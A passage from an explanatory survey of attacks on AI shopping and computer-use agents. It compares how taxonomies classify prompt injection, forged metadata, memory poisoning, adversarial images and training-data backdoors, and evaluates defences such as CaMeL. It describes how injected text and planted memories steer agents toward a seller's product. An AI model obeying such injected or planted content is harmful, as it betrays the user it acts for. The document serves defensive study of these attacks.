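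Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow this process. They insert an attacker's text into the result of a single tool call, then give the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. The benchmark has 155 such sequences, some with about 48 earlier conversations already in memory, and supports five memory systems. An attack counts as successful only if it works after the session in which the agent read the text, which excludes immediate reactions to the injection. All five systems were susceptible, to very different degrees. When a language model revised the text using feedback from trial runs, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%.

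Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways the text can survive. In persistence, the software keeps fetching the original record. In propagation, the agent acts on the record in a later session and the software saves a description of that action, creating a second record with the same content. Deleting the first record then no longer removes that content. In the kettle example, each purchase of the seller's brand would add to the evidence that the user likes it.

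With skills, the agent also learns a procedure from its own behaviour. Dash and colleagues point out that some agents refine a skill each time they use it and treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed. A harmful step can therefore become more established with use. This resembles training, but the skill is still a text file that someone could read and correct.

An injection becomes data poisoning in the strict sense if a developer records agents' runs and later trains a model on them. A run in which the agent obeyed the seller's sentence would then pair a page containing this kind of text with the action "add to basket". Removing failed runs from the data might not exclude this run, because it looks like a success if the kettle cost £38 and the user accepted it. A model trained on enough of these runs might learn to obey sentences it would previously have ignored, with the injection's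 wording as the trigger.

None of the studies described here demonstrates this conversion. The nearest evidence is the fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share of the data. If that holds for recorded runs, a developer couldn't rely on many clean runs to offset the poisoned ones. But the researchers gave their poisoned samples the same trigger, whereas the injections that agents encounter would vary in wording and purpose and might not teach a model any consistent behavior.

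### Attempts to manipulate memory in the field

Companies have already tried to plant favourable records in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Freely available tools generate links containing such prompts, so a website owner needs no technical skill to use them.

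The prompts were mostly behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A click opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. Some prompts put whole passages of advertising copy into memory.

This attack has the same aim as variant D, but unlike in the web-page attacks above, the text arrives as the user's own message because the user clicked the link. An assistant that ignored every command in outside content would therefore still accept it. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, this is closer to direct prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to an otherwise harmless user request.

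Microsoft doesn't report how often the attempts worked. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. The count covers distinct prompts found in emails, so it leaves out buttons that appear only on websites. It also doesn't measure how many people clicked or later received a biased recommendation.

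## How the main taxonomies sort these attacks

Researchers can call corrupted memory poisoning or injection, depending on whether they care more about its delayed effect or the way it gets in. A taxonomy settles such questions in advance. Whoever designs it picks a sorting principle, meaning the differences between attacks that separate one class from another, and treats the rest as detail. The five kettle variants form different groups under each of the usual principles:

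- **By stage**, variant E stands alone, because the seller acts during training. In the other four, he acts on a finished model.
- **By capability**, A, B and C belong together, since each takes only control of a listing. D may take no more than that, while E takes control over some training data.
- **By the property violated**, all five are the same attack. Each makes the agent serve the seller, which is a violation of integrity.
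- **By mechanism**, all five differ. The agent misjudges a picture, obeys a stranger, mistakes where data came from, trusts a false record or acts on a planted association.
- **By place in the system**, A, B and C are in the current observation, D is in memory and E is in the weights.

Grouping attacks by who can carry them out is more useful to a marketplace that vets its sellers, while grouping them by when they happen is more useful to a developer who cleans training data. Neither grouping is more correct. Problems arise when someone assumes that a class name covers the same attacks in two taxonomies, or when an attack fits no class.

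### NIST's division between predictive and generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their index first separates attacks on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative AI. It then sorts each group mostly by the property the attacker violates, so one attack can appear several times. Indirect prompt injection has entries with the same identifier under availability, integrity and privacy, because an injected sentence can disable an agent, misdirect it or make it leak data.

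Data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning appear in both halves of the index, so Variant E counts as backdoor poisoning whatever kind of model the developer trains. Evasion, the class for adversarial examples, appears only under predictive AI, and indirect prompt injection appears only under generative AI. Because these two classes have different targets, the question of whether an injection is a kind of adversarial example hardly arises in this scheme.

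Variant A falls between them. The shopping agent's model generates text, which puts it in the generative half, but that half has no entry for evasion. The altered photo contains no prompt, so it doesn't fit prompt injection either. The NIST report discusses perturbations of multimodal models (models that process several kinds of input, such as images and text) only in its closing discussion, outside the attack classes.

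One could classify variant A as evasion because the agent does a classifier's job when it judges which kettle looks better. One could also divide the agent into parts, treating its vision encoder as predictive and its language model as generative. Both readings are reasonable, but the index supports neither. A team that used the generative half of the taxonomy as a checklist for its shopping agent would miss the altered photo. A team building a robot on a vision-language-action model could miss printed patches in the same way.

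The report lists corruption of a retrieval system's knowledge base as a technique of indirect prompt injection. This makes sense if attacks are classified by the attacker's capability, because the attacker changes a resource that the system reads and leaves the training data alone. It also means that a false record can count as prompt injection even if it contains no instruction. If the agent's memory counts as a knowledge base, variant D is also indirect prompt injection.

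Even within the report, the chapters and the index group attacks differently. The chapter on generative AI covers data poisoning under supply chain attacks. The index lists only model poisoning under that heading and puts data poisoning under availability and integrity. The chapter groups data poisoning by how the bad data reaches a developer, while the index groups it by the harm it does.

NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists no edition later than March 2025. It also notes that NIST plans to correct an error on the first of the two index pages. This error probably does not explain the gap for variant A, since the table of contents also has a section on evasion only under predictive AI. Vassilev and colleagues describe their taxonomy as a starting point and not as exhaustive.

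### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

MITRE, an American non-profit, published *ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in 2020 and still updates it. *ATLAS* distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as gaining access or staying in a system, from techniques, which are the methods used to achieve them. The entries need not be mutually exclusive, because an analyst can describe one incident as a chain of several techniques.

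MITRE tags each technique with the kinds of system it applies to and grades its maturity. The highest grade, "Realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. The table paraphrases the main definitions in the July 2026 version. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching documents and adding them to a model's input.

| Technique | What the attacker does | AI systems | Maturity |
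|---|---|---|---|
| Craft Adversarial Data | Modifies an input so that the model produces the effect he wants | Predictive | Realized |
| Evade AI Model | Uses such an input, or a deepfake, to stop a model from identifying content correctly | Predictive | Realized |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Places a prompt in data that the model takes in from another source | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
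| Training Data Poisoning | Manipulates data for training or fine-tuning to influence the model's behaviour | All three | Realized |
| RAG Poisoning | Puts malicious content into data that a retrieval system indexes | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Manipulates the context of an agent's model to change its behaviour persistently | Generative, agentic | Demonstrated |

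MITRE defines adversarial data broadly. The change can be perceptible if the attacker's aim allows it, and the attacker can find it by manual trial and error. On this wording alone, the injected sentence in variant B would qualify, because the seller has modified a page to make the model do what he wants. The two entries are separate because prompt injection has its own definition and adversarial data is tagged only as "predictive".

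That tag creates the same gap for variant A as the NIST index does. The definitions fit the altered photo well, and one sub-technique describes how the seller would make it, by optimising on proxy models and relying on transfer. But a developer who searches only the techniques tagged "agentic" will not find this attack. The definitions don't exempt generative models, so they would also cover the production models that Zhang and colleagues got to misread altered photographs.

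The taxonomy splits Variant E in two. Training Data Poisoning has all three tags, and its definition mentions backdoors that specific inputs activate. Inserting the trigger into an input is a separate sub-technique, which again has only the "predictive" tag. The agent's developer would therefore find an entry for the poisoned data but not for the logo the seller later adds to his listing.

The closest match for variant C is MITRE's False RAG Entry Injection, in which the attacker hides a fake document inside a real one and the model takes the fake for a separate search result. The fake may have its own title, author and date. In variant C, the seller does much the same with a price and a rating. The match is only partial if the agent reads the listing directly from the shop's page instead of from a retrieval database.

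Chains of techniques are most useful where the categories overlap. According to MITRE, an attacker can plant memories through direct or indirect prompt injection. If variant B's sentence ends up in the agent's memory, an analyst can record indirect prompt injection followed by context poisoning instead of choosing one. Context poisoning also covers instructions that persist only for the rest of a conversation, such as a sentence from the listing that still influences the agent at checkout.

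A maturity grade applies to the whole technique and may not hold for a particular version of it. Evade AI Model is graded "Realized", but the examples in its definition are malware detectors, network scanning and biometric checks. Transfer from a proxy model, which the kettle seller would need, is graded only "Demonstrated". The grades are therefore not evidence that dishonest sellers already use altered photos.

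### A legal list and a developers' list

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) has a much shorter list. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The grouping is useful even though a shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk.

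The description does not distinguish between predictive and generative AI, so variant A fits it easily. Prompt injection has no entry of its own. Variant B falls under adversarial examples on the broad reading of the term, which counts obeying a stranger as a mistake. The forged metadata in variant C and the false record in variant D are also inputs that the seller designed to mislead the model. Neither is training data, so data poisoning fits them less well.

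OWASP writes for people who build applications. Its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications includes agent goal hijack, and memory and context poisoning. "Goal hijack" describes a result, which is that the agent pursues someone else's aim, and variant B is a clear example. In variants A and C, the agent still tries to find its user the best kettle, so they count as goal hijack only if the term covers any manipulation of the agent's decisions. Variant D belongs under memory and context poisoning. Variant E best matches the data and model poisoning entry in the 2025 edition of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications.

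### Eight classes by decisive mechanism

Academic schemes can draw finer distinctions because they do not have to serve as laws or checklists. Kim and colleagues, for instance, have a separate class for malicious data injection, where variant C fits more naturally than it does in most schemes.

The strictest attempt at separate classes is that of Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*. They screened 186 sources on attacks against AI agents, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks. Each attack belongs to exactly one class, according to the mechanism that is decisive for it. The classes and the number of attacks in each are:

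1. prompt injection and action hijacking (57)
2. attacks on tools, their descriptions and the actions they offer (70)
3. poisoning of memory and retrieval stores (34)
4. attacks that spread between agents (18)
5. backdoors and other compromises that wait for a trigger (19)
6. attacks through the execution of code or computer commands (24)
7. malicious skills and other supply chain attacks (51)
8. manipulation of goals, tasks and plans (11)

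In borderline cases, an attack belongs to the memory class only if it cannot work without poisoning the stored state. If a stored document only delivers an instruction, the attack is still a prompt injection. Variant D belongs to the memory class because the later purchase would not happen without the false record.

Truong-Le and colleagues describe in detail one disagreement between coders, about a backdoor that took effect while the agent was using a tool. One coder put it in the tool class, where the harm appeared, and the other put it in the backdoor class. The final label was backdoor, because using the tool only gave the planted behaviour an opportunity to appear. By the same reasoning, variant E is a backdoor attack even though its effect is a click on a web page.

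The rules leave some overlap. Truong-Le and colleagues assign AgentPoison to the memory class because the attack corrupts what the agent retrieves. But AgentPoison also needs a trigger phrase in the user's request, and its inventors call it a backdoor. The backdoor class covers triggers in skills, workflows and tools as well as in model weights. AgentPoison therefore seems to fit both classes, and in explaining their choice, Truong-Le and colleagues address only why it is not an ordinary prompt injection.

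The agreement between the two coders gives some idea of how well the classes work. They assigned the same class to 78.62% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified, so they disagreed on 34. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.75:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 14% of attacks, so the coders did far better than guessing. However, the comparison covers only the attacks that both coders identified, which were 164 of the 367 they recorded between them. They apparently found it harder to agree on what counts as one attack than on how to classify it.

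All 19 backdoor attacks in the data activate when a trigger appears, and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread between agents. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns partly reflect how they defined the classes. They also caution that the counts measure how often the literature describes an attack, not how common or serious it is in practice.

Variant A again fits no class. The review's exclusion of "direct adversarial examples without downstream agentic action" doesn't apply, because the altered photo leads to a purchase. But none of the eight mechanisms is misperceiving an image. The class for computer-use agents covers abuse of their ability to execute actions, and this agent executes its clicks correctly. Its goals and plans are also intact.

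The way the researchers built the scheme may explain the missing class. They derived the classes from the attacks they had collected, and their search terms included injection, poisoning, backdoors and hijacking, but not adversarial examples, perturbations or patches. The general term "attack" could still have found studies of these, but because the search didn't target them, the missing class is weak evidence that altered images don't matter to agents.

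### Nine labels for one injection

A scheme can also describe each attack by several properties instead of assigning it to a single class. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) does this for indirect prompt injection. It classifies the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it, because the same words can be harmless or hostile depending on the context. For example, if a document contains an instruction to send a report to some address, an agent told to summarise the document should treat the instruction as content, while an agent told to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

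A property counts as a dimension only if no other dimension fully captures it and it affects what a defence has to do. Nine properties meet both conditions, and each has two possible values. The right-hand column below gives the values for variant B. These labels are an interpretation, since the kettle does not appear in the original description of the scheme.

| Dimension | Possible values | Variant B |
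|---|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted or trusted | Untrusted, if the agent distinguishes sellers from the shop |
| Fragmentation | One payload or several | One |
| Visibility | The user can see the text, or it is hidden | Visible |
| Interpretability | A person can read it directly, or has to decode it | Directly readable |
| Conditionality | The instruction always applies, or only under a condition | Always applies |
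| Change to the agent | No lasting change, or a change to memory, skills or settings | No lasting change |
| Topic | Unrelated or related to the user's task | Related |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content | Only the content, since the agent was going to buy a kettle anyway |
| Original task | The attacker wants it to fail, or to succeed as well | Fail, since the user wanted the best kettle |

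Small changes to the attack or the system change individual labels. If the agent treats everything on the shop's website as trustworthy, the source label changes even though the seller's sentence stays the same. If the sentence tells the agent to remember the brand, variant B becomes variant D, and the attack is labeled as one that modifies the agent. Chang and colleagues label the intended effect and report the actual result separately, so an attack keeps its labels even when it fails against a model.

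The nine dimensions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Since testing all of them would be difficult, Chang and colleagues looked at pairs of values. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 144. Nine existing benchmarks together covered 125 of these and missed 19. Of the 19 missed, 15 were among the 36 combinations of two less common values, such as hidden, conditional or fragmented instructions.

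They then tested whether such gaps can hide successful attacks. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo's simulated workplace in which injections against GPT-5.6-Luna had never succeeded. A language model rewrote each case so that the instruction was conditional, related to the user's task, and aimed only at the content of an action. With no added defence, seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded, so the model was vulnerable to some attacks even though it had resisted all the original ones. The experiment was small, and it changed all three properties and the wording at once, so it does not show which change made the difference.

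Variant B has two of these three properties, and it would have all three if the seller addressed his sentence only to agents looking for a kettle. A low score on a benchmark full of unrelated, unconditional commands would therefore be weak evidence that the shopping agent is safe from him.

The scheme applies only to attacks that contain an instruction, so it leaves out variants A and C and false memories that reach the store without a command. Chang and colleagues suggest that future versions could also classify injections by medium, such as text, image or audio. This would help with commands written inside pictures, but not with variant A, whose photo contains no instruction.

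### The five variants side by side

The table shows where each scheme places each variant. Placements marked with an asterisk are interpretations, including every case where a scheme seems to have no place for a variant. The others follow from the schemes' own wording.

| Scheme | A: altered photo | B: injected sentence | C: forged metadata | D: false memory | E: poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
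| Vassilev and colleagues | No class for generative AI* | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection* | Indirect prompt injection* | Backdoor poisoning |
| MITRE | Evade AI Model, despite the "predictive" tag* | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | False RAG Entry Injection* | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Training Data Poisoning |
| EU AI Act | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples* | Adversarial examples* | Adversarial examples* | Data poisoning |
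| OWASP | No clear place* | Agent goal hijack | No clear place* | Memory and context poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No matching class* | Prompt injection and action hijacking | Prompt injection and action hijacking* | Memory and retrieval poisoning | Backdoors |
| Chang and colleagues | Outside the scheme* | Described by all nine labels | Outside the scheme* | "Agent modifying", if an instruction plants the record | Outside the scheme* |

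The schemes agree most on variant E, because almost all of them treat attacks on training separately, and least on variant A. The AI Act, which has the shortest list in the table, has the clearest place for variant A. The more detailed schemes often divide attacks by type of system or by known agent attacks, which can leave no clear place for an old technique used against a new kind of system.

Every placement of Variant C in the table has an asterisk. Truong-Le and colleagues' placement is plausible because they describe prompt injection as a failure to separate instructions from data, and mention that agents may also mistake untrusted content for evidence or authority. But a single success rate for that class would mislead readers about GPT-5.2, which resisted commands far better than forged records in tests by Choi and colleagues.

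### One class or several labels

Because the classes are exclusive, each of the 284 attacks in the review appears once, the shares add up to 100%, and a company can make one team responsible for each class. Researchers must also identify what goes wrong in each attack, because the rules require a decisive mechanism. This is useful in cases like the disputed backdoor, where the tool was working normally and securing it would not have addressed the cause.

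The same rule discards information when an attack has two essential steps. Suppose the seller's description tells the agent to save his brand as the user's favourite. Truong-Le and colleagues would class this as memory poisoning, because the later purchase depends on the stored record. Someone who reads only the class name might check the memory store but not the product page that the record came from. The scheme reduces this risk by separately recording where the attack enters, what activates it and how long it persists.

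Independent labels preserve such details and show which combinations nobody has tested. But they take more work, because an analyst needs to know the user's task, the available actions and the system's trust policy. They also require judgement. In labelling benchmark cases, Chang and colleagues treated booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, but a travel company might reasonably consider them the same.

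Labels also do not determine which attacks to include. The nine dimensions describe an attack in detail only after someone has decided that it is an injection, and they do not cover an altered photo. Combining both methods therefore seems best for agents. Each attack would have a class for its mechanism, including one for misperceived inputs, and separate labels for its point of entry, medium, activation condition and duration. Variant B could then stay classed as an injection while its duration changes from one task to many, and variant A would have a class even if people disagreed about whether the agent's model is predictive or generative.

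## Which defences work against which attacks

If two attacks belong in the same category for practical purposes, a defence that stops one should at least weaken the other. Defences can change how the model perceives its input or whose instructions it follows, control where its training data and memories come from, or limit what its actions can do.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway. Mądry and colleagues express the developer's problem as

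minimise over θ the average of [ max over d in S of L(θ; x + d, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights and the average covers all training images x and their labels y. For each batch of images, the developer uses projected gradient descent to find harmful changes within the budget, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. With ten attack steps per update, this takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

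Adversarial training should weaken variant A as long as the seller keeps the changes within the budget used in training. It gives no guarantee outside that budget, which is why the digit classifier that withstood small changes failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background. Agents are also harder to train this way because a page with eight kettles has no label that gives the right action. Mixing attacked observations into training gave poor results in most of the games and control tasks that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried. This evidence comes from classifiers, games and simulated control, so the benefit for a shopping agent is an inference.

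Training on altered photos doesn't help against the other four variants, because they don't depend on the model misreading pixels. A developer could train the model on injected sentences instead, but that would teach it whose instructions to follow, which is a different skill from reading altered photos correctly.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, because a stronger attack might find a harmful change that the developer's attack missed. Randomised smoothing provides one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the bound that researchers now use in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method works as follows:

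1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most frequent answer.

Suppose the most frequent answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂. No change to the image can then alter the result if its total size is below the certified radius

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Total size here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The guarantee holds because changing the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most copies get the same answer as before.

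Suppose a model has to label the seller's photo "premium" or "basic". With σ = 0.5, it labels 99% of the noisy copies "basic" and 1% "premium". The radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

This certificate covers only about a fifth of the change that several of the attacks above could make to a small photo. A photo of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values. Changing each by 8/255, the budget in those attacks, gives a total change of 8/255 × √30,000, or about 5.4. The certificate covers the equivalent of changing every value by 1.7/255. To cover the full change at the same 99%, σ would have to be about 2.3, more than twice the distance from black to white, and the noise would destroy the picture.

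The developer also has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. At every step, an agent would need to process many noisy copies of its input and choose the most common action, which would take considerable computation. Smoothing could rule out very faint versions of variant A, but it doesn't protect against the other variants, which don't work through small changes to pixels.

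### Training models to rank instructions

For variant B, developers can train a model to rank instructions by source. The system prompt ranks highest, then the user, and commands in web pages or tool results have no authority. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) mentions fine-tuning and preference optimisation as the usual methods. In preference optimisation, each training example can contain a user's task, a planted command and two responses, one that continues the task and one that obeys the command. Training makes the first response more probable and the second less probable.

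Choi and colleagues credit this kind of training for GPT-5.2's resistance to injected commands, but it did not protect the model against forged records. The genuine price and the seller's forged one reach the model in the same tool result and have the same rank, so the model cannot use rank to tell them apart. Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training to teach models to distinguish trusted from untrusted parts within the data.

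More capable models still need such training. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several sizes of two open model families, Qwen3 and Gemma-4, and found that without a defence, the larger models followed injected instructions more often.

Ranking doesn't address variant A, where the photo contains no instructions, or variant E, where the model itself has learned the unwanted behaviour. Its effect on variant D depends on the agent's software. Hermes, for example, puts its memory into the system prompt, so a false record in memory could get the highest rank.

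### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain the model can mark outside text instead, a technique known as spotlighting. The software encloses or encodes everything that comes from a tool, and the developer explains in the system prompt that text in this form is data.

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on the AgentDojo benchmark. One handwritten attack succeeded in 45.1% of cases without a defence and 0.3% with spotlighting. However, spotlighting also lowered the share of tasks that the agent completed when it wasn't attacked, from 85% to 62.5%. When the user's request was repeated after the outside text instead, the attack succeeded in 17.6% of cases, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Six other wordings of the attack succeeded in less than 4% of cases even without a defence, so the evidence for spotlighting in these tests comes from a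 single attack.

Marking the whole page as untrusted also puts the same mark on the platform's real price and the seller's forged one. Marking would help with variant C only if the software could mark the two prices separately.

### Screening training data

Developers need to defend against Variant E before they train the model. They can remove suspicious documents, accept data only from known sources, or limit how much any one source contributes.

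The results of Souly and colleagues indicate roughly how good a filter has to be. If 250 poisoned documents have to reach training, however large the dataset, an attacker must submit 2,500 when the filter catches 90% of them and 25,000 when it catches 99%. Someone who can generate pages automatically may be able to produce either number, but large batches from one source are easier to notice.

False alarms matter less than in most filtering problems, because the developer can spare some clean documents. If clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model in that study trained on roughly 155 million documents, so a filter that wrongly removed one in a thousand would discard about 155,000. Recognising poisoned documents is harder, because the developer doesn't know the trigger and a record of an agent buying a kettle with a certain logo looks like any other purchase.

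In variants A to D the seller acts after training, so screening the training data has no effect unless a developer later trains on recorded runs that contain these attacks.

### Controlling what enters memory

The same idea applies to memory in variant D. The software can record where each item came from and refuse to save a preference unless the user stated it. A product page could then no longer add a preference for the seller's brand to memory. Dash and colleagues found a large gap between Hermes and OpenClaw in their experiments, which suggests that such choices matter, although they compared two products and did not test one particular rule.

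An agent with a rule to trust the user would still save the text planted by the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because that text arrives as the user's own message.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes limits of two other defences, A-MemGuard and SMSR. A-MemGuard compares related memories and depends on a reliable consensus among them. An attacker who plants many agreeing records, as in the attack by Dong and colleagues on shared memory, might create that consensus. SMSR relies on protected keys to establish a record's origin, and its evaluation mostly used synthetic business scenarios. Establishing a record's origin also doesn't establish that its content is true. A correctly labelled note that "the seller claims an excellent rating" is harmless only if the agent takes the label into account.

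These controls can keep variants B and C from lasting beyond one task, but the agent can still buy the wrong kettle in that task.

### Least privilege and user confirmation

Designers can limit the damage from successful attacks by giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. The shopping agent might be allowed to make one purchase of up to £40 in one shop. It could not buy a £60 kettle or email the user's address to a stranger, even if an altered photo, an injected sentence or a backdoor had misled it.

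Least privilege is therefore relevant to all five variants, but it prevents none of them. The seller's £38 kettle is within the limit, so the user can still end up with the worse of two permitted products. The limit must also depend on information the seller can't forge. A cap enforced by the payment provider would hold, but one that relies on the agent's reading of the price could fail in variant C.

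Someone also has to write the permissions. Progent, one such system, can have the agent's own model write them for each task. Xu and colleagues tested this on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. It reduced the average success rate of injections from 16.7% to 4.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%, because the policies allowed some injected actions and blocked some actions the tasks needed.

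How well user confirmation works depends on what the user sees. In variant A, the photo looks normal to a person, so a buyer who compares the kettle with the alternatives may notice that it is ordinary. In variant C, the agent may repeat the forged figures when it asks the user to approve "a £35 kettle with an excellent rating". The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked made the same kind of mistake, so approval gave little protection there.

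### CaMeL and the planner that reads no web pages

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by fixing the agent's steps before it reads any outside content. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

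1. A privileged model, the planner, reads only the user's request and other trusted information. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs information from outside content, the interpreter passes that content to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value, such as a name or a price.
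4. The interpreter stores each value with labels that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For the kettle, the plan might be to fetch all listings, have the quarantined model extract a price and a quality score from each, discard any above £40 and buy the one with the highest score. The seller's sentence in variant B can't add a step to this program, because the planner never reads it. As Nikolaou and colleagues point out, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable.

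That is enough for the seller in this task. The altered photo in variant A can raise his kettle's quality score from 5 to 9, and the forged metadata in variant C can change its price from £60 to £35. Even the sentence in variant B might cause the quarantined model to return a score of 10. In each case, the agent follows the plan as written but buys the wrong kettle.

The same reasoning gives mixed results for the other two variants. In variant E, the logo appears only in the listing, so a poisoned planner never receives its trigger. A poisoned quarantined model would receive it, but could only return a false value. In variant D, the false record can influence the plan if the software treats memory as trusted and gives it to the planner.

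### When policies can protect the values

CaMeL's policies are meant to protect the values inside the plan. A policy could require the price to come from the platform's own price field, which would stop variant C if the software keeps this field separate from the seller's text. No equivalent policy exists for variant A, because the quality score is a judgement about material that the seller supplied, and banning all of it would leave the agent nothing to compare.

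Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL against forged records, and only the strict version blocked all 108 attacks. The other defences they tested, including CaMeL with normal policies, let through 22.2% to 50.0% of them. The strict version also tracks implicit flows, where untrusted data influences a decision without being copied into the tool call. For example, the seller's score doesn't appear in the command "buy item 21", but it determines which item the agent buys. Strict tracking would label this purchase as dependent on the seller, so the agent would have to refuse it or ask the user. The same would apply to any choice among listings, because every such choice depends on what sellers provide.

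Policies also permit some data flows that a critic might count as attacks. In a test in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to book one hotel, and the attacker planted a recommendation for another in the hotel reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, which AgentDojo scored as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) traces one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation to the same cause. Showing public reviews to a user is a normal part of the task, so there is no reason for a policy to forbid it.

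Agents must also preserve the labels when they pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested injections against systems in which one agent delegates to others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and in 0.0% when the agents also kept instructions and untrusted data apart in their messages to each other.

### What CaMeL costs

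Injected commands rarely succeed against CaMeL. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded (0.14%), and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successes in 629 attempts against an adapted version of CaMeL.

The defended agents also got much less done. In tests by Xu and colleagues, they completed 24.9% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents, and they used 93,700 tokens per task instead of 28,000. On 8 of the 15 models, the final program failed to run in more than 15% of cases, and on one of these in 68%. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured a similar overhead on GPT-4o, with 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens for the median task.

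Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code, and it was modest for the strongest models they tested. The 24.9% figure therefore mostly reflects small models and should not be used to predict the loss for the best ones.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, uses fixed rules instead of model-written programs. The rules let the agent change something only if the user's request names the affected item, recipient or amount, or the user confirms the change. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 28.1% of tasks with 17.1 thousand tokens each. A user who asks for "the best kettle" has not named a specific kettle, so the system would have to ask the user which one to buy instead of letting the agent choose.

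### Fixed plans on a changing screen

Web pages make it harder to plan ahead, because the planner can't see which pop-ups or buttons will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) therefore had the planner write branches for many possible screens. A quarantined vision model identifies what is on the screen, and the interpreter chooses the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

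Every branch is a decision that a false observation can influence. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with both deceptive page elements and perturbed pixels. An altered advertising banner misdirected the agent's clicks even when a second model checked the first model's answers. The plan remained intact, as it would in variant A. The researchers ran CaMeL without data-flow policies because a click, which might close a banner or confirm a payment, has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

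The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues report that, with five attempts allowed per task, it retained up to 57% of the performance of a large commercial model. With one attempt, the isolated agent completed 28.4% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on a new benchmark. They succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and in 89.5% against one with a fixed plan but no limits on values. The paper's system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch, such as permitted websites and values, and checks outgoing requests against them. It blocked all 199 attacks and kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's performance on clean tasks. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when an action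 breaks the limits in force at that moment, so it favours a system built to enforce them.

The results on WASP, an independent benchmark, are more informative for a shop where all sellers share one website. Restricting the agent to approved websites stopped five attacks that led to other sites, but all 14 that misused another function of the same site succeeded. COBRA also blocked these 14 once it had an approved description of the site's functions.

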